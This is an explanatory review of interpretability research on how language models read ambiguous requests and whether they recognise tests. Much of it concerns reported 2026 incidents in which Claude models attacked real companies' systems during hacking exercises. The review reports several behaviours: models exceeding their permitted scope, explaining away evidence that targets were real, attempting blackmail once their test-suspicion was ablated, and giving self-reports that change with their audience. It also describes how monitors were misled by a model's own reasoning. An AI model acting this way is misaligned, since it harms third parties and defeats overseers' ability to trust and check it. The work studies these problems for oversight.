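Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). He reproduced several findings, but in the two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. He could not replicate the experiments on rhyme and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in his replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

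One example from Gurnee and colleagues resembles a choice between readings. The model was given a series of past choices ending in A and told that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with a single letter. Although the prompt named both strategies, the words that ranked highly were mainly about repeating in the happy version and about switching in the sad one. Swapping the two sets of words reversed the model's choice in both versions.

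### Whether competing readings appear together

Gurnee and colleagues also tested ambiguous inputs, but these were artificial. In sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the initial vector of the country's name with a blend of two countries:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They varied α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as α rose. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some value of α. Even for the most ambiguous blends, the activations for individual prompts mostly settled on one country. The verbalizable part of the activation settled first, while the rest was still often between the two countries halfway through the network.

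The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who had suggested a test like this, describe the result as an all-or-none representation of one possibility. The result doesn't imply that a model would settle on one reading of the archive request. The test used a blend of France and China rather than a word with two meanings, and the model never encountered such inputs in training. The model would also gain nothing by keeping both countries available, whereas keeping both readings of the request available could help if a later sentence showed that the user meant the wide one.

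The lens can show two ideas at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy a sentence while concentrating on both citrus fruits and farm animals. When a word for one idea ranked in the top ten at a token, a word for the other did too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two appeared independently. When the researchers replaced the animals with an arithmetic problem, the figure was 9%, against an expected 29%, so the fruit and the computed answer tended to appear at different tokens. If working out what a request means is more like calculating than holding an idea in mind, two readings might also appear at different tokens, and an overseer who checked only one token could miss a reading.

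Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases. Nanda and two collaborators found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" ranked highly at the end of puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Qwen normally recognised the pun on "beat" in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one example with steering against these tokens, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast instead. In a wider test of six prompts with 50 responses each, the steering also made Qwen less likely to recognise the context.

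These findings are preliminary. The tokens also appeared after gibberish, steering at any single position didn't work, and ablating the tokens had little effect. In a commentary, Nanda also notes that the tokens may indicate confusion or be a side effect of interpretation. At best, they are a signal that a sentence needs interpreting, like the general ambiguity signal that some probes detect. They don't identify either meaning of "beat".

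None of these experiments tested whether both readings of an ambiguous request would appear together in the lens. The archive request would also be a difficult case, because its readings differ in how the words are grouped, so "old", "reports" and "tables" could all rank highly on either reading. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them.

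They also built a version called the oracle lens, which produces short phrases. At one point in some faulty code, its output for Haiku 4.5 included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. A phrase like "only the old tables" could separate the two readings, which single words can't do. But on average the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, after the researchers adjusted for how the activations normally vary. The method also requires training two extra models.

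### Where in a long run to look

An agent that sorts hundreds of files may write thousands of tokens, and each has an activation at every layer. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, used the Jacobian lens to decide which of them to examine. They chose a set of words V related to the information they wanted and computed what they call loudness:

loudness = log Σ lens(h)_v for the words v in V

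The researchers tested this with two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, navigating small grids. The words concerned direction, such as "left" and "vertical". To find out which move a model favoured at a given point in its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off there and forced it to answer. They then trained probes to predict that move.

A simple direction probe for GPT-OSS had an accuracy of 0.80 at the loudest positions and 0.61 at random ones, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers excluded tokens in or near written direction words. The loudness of words about the grid's layout didn't predict how well the direction probes worked. A second set of probes, which predicted which side of the agent the goal was on, also did better at loud positions. That label came from the grid, so the result wasn't just an effect of forcing the model to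 answer.

Yet the lens was almost useless for naming the move. The direction word it ranked highest scored 0.27 for GPT-OSS and 0.33 for Qwen. The lens located information about the next move, but the researchers needed a probe to extract it. They tested only one kind of task and made no claim about what caused the moves.

For the archive task, an overseer could use words like "date", "all" and "every" to find where the model was probably working out which files to move. The overseer might still need a separate probe for each reading to tell the wide one from the narrow one. That would require thinking of both readings beforehand, which the lens was supposed to make unnecessary.

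### Descriptions in whole sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce paragraphs instead of word lists. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

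L = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to reconstruct. The researchers score reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language.

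Researchers have used the method to find at least one reading that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

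The training data explains how the model could have learned to switch languages, but it doesn't establish that representing the user as a Russian speaker caused any particular reply. The faulty examples might have taught the model to answer certain prompts in Russian directly, with that representation as a by-product.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more direct causal test with poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description, then had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description into activations. They scaled the difference between these two activations and added it to the model's own activation at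 the end of the first line.

With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. So the part of the description about the rhyme corresponded to something that could change the output. The experiment doesn't show this for the rest of the description, since the researchers changed every rhyme-related word at once.

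Some of that description was false, since the prompt has no line about grabbing the carrot and eating it quickly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations and find that they usually get the theme right and the details wrong. For example, when a text refers to a historical dynasty, the description may include a particular king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

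Errors of this kind would be a serious problem for the archive request. Its two readings, "archive old reports and old tables" and "archive old reports and all tables", share a theme and differ in one detail of the sort the verbalizer gets wrong.

The verbalizer might also do the interpreting itself. If the activation preserves the words of the request, the verbalizer, as a language model, could recover them and choose its own reading. Its description could then state only the narrow reading even if the original model had represented both. Checking for repetition across tokens wouldn't catch this mistake, because the verbalizer might interpret the phrase the same way at every token.

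### Asking the model about its own state

To check whether a model reports its internal state correctly, researchers need to know what that state was, and one way to know is to create it themselves. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that somebody might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While the model read this message, they added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. The model named the right concept in most trials, and the word didn't appear earlier in its reply.

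The reports seem to depend on a small group of attention heads that copy verbalizable content from one token to another. Turning these heads off reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while turning off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. A model's report can therefore depend on its earlier activations rather than being made up when the model is asked.

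But identifying a concept is easier than identifying a cause. A model might correctly report that it had been thinking about every table in the folder, yet have no information about whether that thought led it to archive sales-table-2026. Evidence also suggests that models misdescribe how they reach answers. Dehaene and Naccache cite 2025 work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had found the sum.

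In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues first asked Sonnet to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its reply for it with the option it had rejected. Sonnet went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases and ended its reply there in 11%. When the researchers instead began its reply with a factual error, or with a choice that clearly didn't suit the person described, Sonnet argued for the mistake only 3% of the time, which shows that it could object.

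These arguments can't explain the choices, because the researchers had made the choices themselves. The word "BUT" ranked highly in the lens just after the unwanted option, although Sonnet almost never voiced an objection. Although Sonnet was defending an option rather than describing what had caused its choice, an overseer who asks why a model archived the 2026 table might receive a similar defence of the narrow reading, whatever had led to the action. As with Gemma's answers about garden path sentences, the model may use different features to answer the question than it used to act.

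### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is more likely to explain that answer because the model can read it while working out what to do. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that models rely on it. When they removed the strongest lens directions from Sonnet's activations as it solved school mathematics problems, its performance suffered much more if it had to answer immediately than if it could write out its working. They suggest that the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

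Nanda gives a related reason for monitoring chains of thought. A single pass through the network allows only a limited number of successive steps, so a model has to write down intermediate results to solve the hardest problems. He doesn't expect monitoring to remain a dependable safeguard, because larger models can do more in one pass.

If this argument is right, a chain of thought is least reliable for decisions that take little computation. Deciding which nouns "old" applies to may be one of them. Boppana and colleagues found that models often settle easy questions early, which is consistent with the argument.

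A model can also leave out an interpretation that appears to have shaped its reply. In a test of Opus 4.5, another AI system supplied fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. The lens ranked "fake", "injection" and "fraud" highly at the search results, which suggests that Opus took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads during a task. The reply gave no sign of this. Nanda says the idea wouldn't have occurred to him on a first reading, and he considers the lens more useful for generating such hypotheses than for confirming them.

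Researchers can test whether a chain of thought includes the real cause of an action by changing a suspected cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model archives sales-table-2026 in 60% of runs, and adding the remark "there is plenty of space in the archive" raises this to 90%. At least a third of the archiving in the second set of runs is due to the remark. If the written reasoning covers only the grammar of "old", it has left out an influence on the action. Choi and colleagues' card games would suit this test because reversing the payoffs changes the incentive without changing the wording of the rule.

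### Readable concepts that don't drive the answer

Like a probe, a readout in words shows what the activations contain, not what the model used. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the difference with eight short passages. One was in Spanish, and "Spanish" ranked highly in the lens whatever the model had to do with it. The researchers then exchanged "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question:

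| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | yes | yes |

The same readable concept drove the first two answers but not the last two. A model can't continue a Spanish passage correctly without using the fact that the passage is in Spanish, so the model must have used another representation of that fact. As with BERT's copies of a parse, a swap that has no effect shows only that the model didn't rely on the representation the researchers changed.

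A word can also rank highly because the model is avoiding it. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier layers in the range where the lens works made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. An overseer who saw "France" in the lens and expected it to be the answer would have misunderstood its role. Similarly, "all tables" might appear in a readout because the model was rejecting that reading.

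The word may sometimes play no role in the answer. In the sentence-copying experiments, mentioning a concept in the prompt was usually enough to put it at the top of the lens's output at some point, even when the model wasn't told to think about it.

### Turning a readout into a causal test

To show that what a readout describes causes the model's behavior, researchers have to change it and measure the effect. Gurnee and colleagues did this after training Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when somebody interrupted its work. They gave the model 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one, and asked for a progress report. Although they didn't ask for a reflection, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had also become more prominent in the lens.

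When the researchers removed 176 related directions, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the directions were responsible for most of the improvement. On a second set of tests, removing directions in the same way undid only part of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive. Both results are averages over many replies, so they don't show what caused any single reply.

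Suppose a readout from the run in which the model archived sales-table-2026 suggests that the model took the archive request to mean every table. The researcher would replace this narrow reading with the wide one in the activations where the readout detected it. If the narrow reading drove the action, only the decision about that file should change.

Exchanging "all" and "old" in the lens would be a poor way to do this, because strengthening "old" might make the model treat the 2026 table itself as old. A steering direction taken from the two explicit requests would be better. A researcher with a natural language autoencoder could instead change "all tables" to "old tables" in the description and steer with the difference between the two reconstructions.

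The text that the model writes after the edit can also complicate the result. Nanda warns that steering may only change how likely a model is to write a particular word, and that the written word may then change what the model does. Holding the text fixed up to the decision rules this out, but, as with patching, a plan that the model has already written could hide the reading's effect.

Comparing an edit to the verbalizable part with a patch of the whole activation from the explicit wide request would help to interpret a failure:

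| Edit to the verbalizable part | Patch of the whole activation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" becomes "no" | "yes" becomes "no" | the reading drove the action through verbalizable directions |
| no change | "yes" becomes "no" | the reading drove the action through another representation |
| "yes" becomes "no" | no change | the edit had an unnatural effect |
| no change | no change | the reading didn't act from this position, or something else was enough to produce "yes" |

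In the last case, the researcher could repeat the patch at the other positions that carry information about the request, then at several together. If the model still archives sales-table-2026 when all these positions carry the wide reading, the narrow reading probably wasn't necessary for the action, even if it appeared clearly in the readout.

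## Test or reality: how models read their situation

A request can be clearly worded while its situation is ambiguous. If somebody asks a model to break into a computer, the model may assume the computer is part of an exercise or that a real company depends on it. These two readings compete in the same way as the two groupings of "old reports and tables", because the right action depends on which is true. The question also matters to anyone who tests models, since a model may behave well in a safety test only because it has recognised the test.

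### Suspicion that a model doesn't voice

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 represented this suspicion without writing it. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one, and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations at those tokens. Another model then checked the descriptions for references to a test or benchmark. A single reference was enough to flag the transcript.

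The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It flagged less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website and two of 50 transcripts of programming work inside Anthropic. Both of those transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

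These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of producing a flag, 26% of transcripts would be flagged. A false alarm rate of one token in a thousand would flag about 5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

The rates changed with factors that should affect suspicion. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like ordinary requests, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences could be noise. Steering the model towards its representation of being tested raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away from that representation lowered the rate.

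The method can miss suspicion, though. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it. The method can also count recognition of a benchmark as suspicion. Some descriptions named SWE-bench, but a model that recognizes a famous benchmark's format might work the same way on a customer's code.

### Removing the suspicion

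Finding out whether suspicion affects behaviour requires an intervention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a similar blackmail scenario. The model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. "Fake" and "fictional" ranked highly in the Jacobian lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers ablated the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "simulation" and "mock", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

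| | Normal | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model's suspicion that it was being tested, or something else represented along the ablated directions, had therefore been preventing blackmail in some runs. In most runs, the model still refused after the ablation and cited ethical grounds in its reasoning. This resembles overdetermination, since the suspicion and the ethical objection may each have been enough for a refusal.

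Some of the ablated words, such as "experiment", have uses besides recognising a test. Ablating 28 unrelated directions would help show whether general damage to the model's reasoning contributed to the 13 attempts.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (November 2026) criticised the company for saying little about how evaluation awareness affects its newer models. A judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for each of three earlier models. But the judge was interpreting readouts, which can't replace an intervention, and cheema objects that the published results don't show the direction or size of any change in behaviour.

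Reading a scenario as a test may not always improve a model's behavior. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it read the blackmail scenario as a test, probably because the scenario looks like a test of ethics. A hacking exercise looks like a test of skill in which the assignment is to attack the target, so reading it as a test could make a harmful action seem acceptable.

### Claude models on the real internet

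In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, said that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It left open whether the models had knowingly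 ignored signs that the systems were real.

In September, Anthropic published a much longer investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It added a fourth incident and withdrew the confident claim about belief, which had rested on what the models wrote in their reasoning. The incidents were:

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
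| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious package in a public software repository, then entered a company's database | simulated |
| Internal research model | entered an unrelated company's system, then stopped | simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | copied and altered a real company's data | real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | entered a third party's system | part of the exercise |

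A model could therefore read its target as simulated, real but included with the owner's permission, or real and off limits. Only the last reading rules out the attack. Anthropic investigated the first three incidents in depth, using the models' written reasoning, follow-up questions, edited transcripts and readouts of activations.

### The same evidence with and without its context

Early in the run, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was on the real internet, in which case publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. When outside security scanners later installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

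To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the system was real, the researchers showed each output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly described only about 1% that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%, a pattern Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

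Some of this gap would be reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the prompt's claim that there was no internet access. Suppose the claim leaves a 1% chance that the systems are real, and a certain output is four times as likely from a real system as from a simulated one. That output raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%, so it would still be sensible to treat the system as simulated. Four such outputs would raise the odds to 256:99, or 72%, if they were independent. They may not be, since a good simulation would get many details right at once. But the run lasted more than 1,800 actions, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

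The two figures also come from different tasks, because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model could skip. The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, which spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating over this question. Its copies judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model itself described 31% that way in its reasoning. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

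Training may have made models habitually assume that they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that makes that assumption is usually right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used it in its reasoning to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive acts. Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias.

### Questions in the middle of a run

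The researchers also cut off Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided to publish the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

The early answers suggest that Mythos 5 could reach the "real" reading at about the time it chose its plan. They don't show that it was using that reading, because the question may have prompted a new inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as one reason to examine activations instead of asking a model whether it suspects a test. The other is that the model might not answer honestly.

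Mythos 5's answers depended on who it was told would see them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. A report of a settled belief shouldn't vary with its audience. The rate was 13% just after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions, a gap too small to support much of a conclusion.

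When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered the probability that its target was real from 5% to 2% or less without any new evidence. Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. The model may also have had no settled estimate and improvised both answers.

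### Stronger signs that the target was real

To find out what Mythos 5's actions depended on, the researchers edited its transcript to add signs that the system was either real or simulated, such as genuine or fake security certificates. They then reran it from two points, one where the model was still exploring the systems it could reach and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package.

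At the second point, signs of a real system increased how often the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But the model went beyond the exercise in about 45% of runs whichever signs were present. At the first point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of runs in every condition.

The researchers then added an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

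If any weakening of the simulation reading made the attack less likely, the certificates should have had some effect. Mythos 5 may have needed to be nearly certain that the target was real before it would stop. Suppose it continues unless it puts the chance of a real target above 90%. Evidence that raises its estimate from 5% to 50% would then change what it writes without stopping the attack, while a plain statement that the target is real would also stop the attack. On this account, the simulation reading did drive the attack, since replacing it with certainty that the target is real stops the attack, and the problem would be that the model accepts too much risk.

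Alternatively, pressure to finish the task may have produced both the attack and the statements about a simulation. The model would then continue until it could no longer explain the evidence away, which would produce the same results. To separate the two accounts, a researcher could design a task that the model can finish only if its surroundings are real. Weak evidence that they are real should then be enough to convince the model if pressure to finish shapes its reading, but not if it simply strongly expects to be in a simulation.

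One training experiment gives some support to the account based on pressure. Anthropic gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 extra training in respecting boundaries, which can include impossible tasks where only accepting failure is rewarded. On a scale where 10 is the most biased, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. The extra training covered several kinds of behaviour, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of learning to accept failure.

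The plain statement may also have worked as a warning. Someone would hardly point out that a system isn't a replica unless that mattered, so Mythos 5 could have taken the line as an instruction to stay away. It did respond to explicit instructions, more often when they were recent. When the researchers added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

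Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing. This effect needn't involve any reading of the situation, because a transcript full of attack steps could by itself make another attack step more likely. The resampled runs all kept the earlier transcript, so they can't show what Mythos 5 would have done if it had seen strong signs from the start that the situation was real.

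### A written conclusion that controls the action

The internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic presented this as encouraging in July. In September, Anthropic reran the model from that point and found that it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. When the researchers replaced the target company's name with a fictitious one, or made its other details look fake, the model never backed off. The rare cases in which it backed off therefore depended on signs that the target was real.

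The researchers also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it:

| Opening supplied by the researchers | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Neutral statement | 14% |
| Statement that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Statement that the environment is real | 100% |

A written conclusion can therefore control what this model does. In the terms used for patching, stating that the environment was real was sufficient to stop the attack. The model may rarely have drawn the conclusion that the company's name supported, which would explain why the name had so little effect. The result is weaker evidence about the original attack because the statement, like steering, may have introduced a reading that the model did not already have.

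If the 5.5% chance of stopping applied independently to each stretch of ten actions, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If the model instead kept the same interpretation from one stretch to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

The model seems to have been somewhat reluctant to attack real systems. The attack began after its assigned target had shut down and the model could no longer complete its task. When the researchers added an instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of discovering the shutdown. When they replayed its deliberation with unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it did not attack them but always searched for simulated targets elsewhere.

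When asked about its bias, the model acknowledged it at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. But the question already stated that the model was explaining away evidence of a real system, so its agreement may only reflect that suggestion.

### Real, but apparently permitted

Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its reasoning that its target was a real website with real users. The company's name was almost identical to the fictional target's, and the model took the site to be part of the exercise because the site was reachable from the exercise network. When asked midway through the attack, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation.

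The researchers reran the attack with different additions to the transcript. Here, intrusive actions include altering data and trying to get past access controls, as opposed to only reading pages or user data:

| Addition | Any action against the real site | Intrusive actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record of a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice from the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
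| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The business record made almost no difference, as one would expect if it only confirmed what the model had already accepted. The notices about permission sharply reduced the attacks. This suggests that the reading behind the attacks was that the organisers had permission to include the site. In Mythos 5's case, by contrast, the evidence changed what the model wrote about its target but hardly changed what it did.

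However, a notice that forbids access might stop a model whatever it had assumed before, even if it had never thought about permission. In the resampled runs, Opus 4.7's reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time, so it may have had no view until somebody asked. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it didn't have permission. Examining its activations for an assumed arrangement, before any question about permission, would help to show whether it held that reading during the attack.

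Even if it did, it wasn't certain. When asked another question, Opus 4.7 put an average probability of 47% on the target being a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% on it being a system built for the exercise, and 25% on it being a real company with no connection to the exercise. If those figures reflect its view during the attack, it went ahead despite estimating a one-in-four chance that the target was off limits.

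The early version of Opus 4.6 also described its targets as part of the exercise, and its reasoning contained no questions about whether it had permission. It had tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. Anthropic examined this incident only briefly.

### Signs of doubt in the activations

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5's activations contradicted its written reasoning. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. It detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated and at 8.2% in matched sentences. The sentences themselves contained no such hedging.

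The researchers also applied a natural language autoencoder to 234 actions where the reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. In one case, the reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page, but the description referred to a real one that had loaded.

These results are consistent with a model that held both readings at once, but Anthropic calls them only weakly suggestive. "Real" is ambiguous in such descriptions, since it may only mean that a page loads and works. The judgment might also have come from the autoencoder's verbalizer rather than the model under study. The verbalizer starts as a copy of that model, and copies of Mythos 5 identified most of the evidence as real when they were shown it out of context.

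The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them, about 4%, the descriptions repeatedly indicated rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions may just be accurate summaries of the text, because the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless.

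Similar signs of rationalisation appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the internal research model wrote that it wouldn't attack a real target and then continued anyway. The researchers found no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. This difference makes it less likely that the autoencoder produces such descriptions at random. But only the answers where the model continued contained arguments for continuing, so the autoencoder could still have been summarising those arguments.

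The company used both tools only to read activations, not to change them. The blackmail study suggests a more direct test, in which a researcher could ablate the directions for "simulation" and related words just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. If the attacks became rarer, the simulation reading probably contributed to them. An unchanged rate would be harder to interpret, as with any ablation that has no effect.

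Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But neither involves changing a possible cause of the model's actions. Editing the transcripts does, so it gives better evidence of what drove those actions, even though Anthropic is less certain how to interpret the results.

### Newer models and outside reviews

To test other models, the company built simulated exercises that a model could complete only by exceeding the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5's reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

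Whenever a model caused severe harm, it also stated a reading of its situation that made the action seem harmless. That reading may have made the model willing to act, or the model may have adopted it because it was already going to act. Models that called their surroundings simulated were also correct in these exercises, so the results are a poor guide to how they would treat real systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a configuration error can't explain it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*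 (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised the test, in which case they might still attack a target they didn't associate with a test.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the original incidents. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that METR's researchers would get the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did publish a related document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe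 it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's own August report, so it can't settle what the models took to be real.

### A monitor that accepted the model's reading

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the attacks. One monitor uses a language model to review transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

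Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model's attack, but probably only because that model's reasoning acknowledged the harm. The monitor flagged nothing in the actions and results alone. An overseer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

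A different classifier checks each proposed action before the model carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack may have looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

Clearer prompts might also have helped. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and the model finds a working connection, it may treat either the statement as false or the connection as simulated. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase such limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to state which systems are in scope. An instruction applies whether the model treats the internet as simulated or real, so the overseer doesn't need to know which reading the model will adopt. The model can still fail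 to follow it, as Mythos 5 often did within three turns of a reminder.

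## Ambiguity in written specifications and training goals

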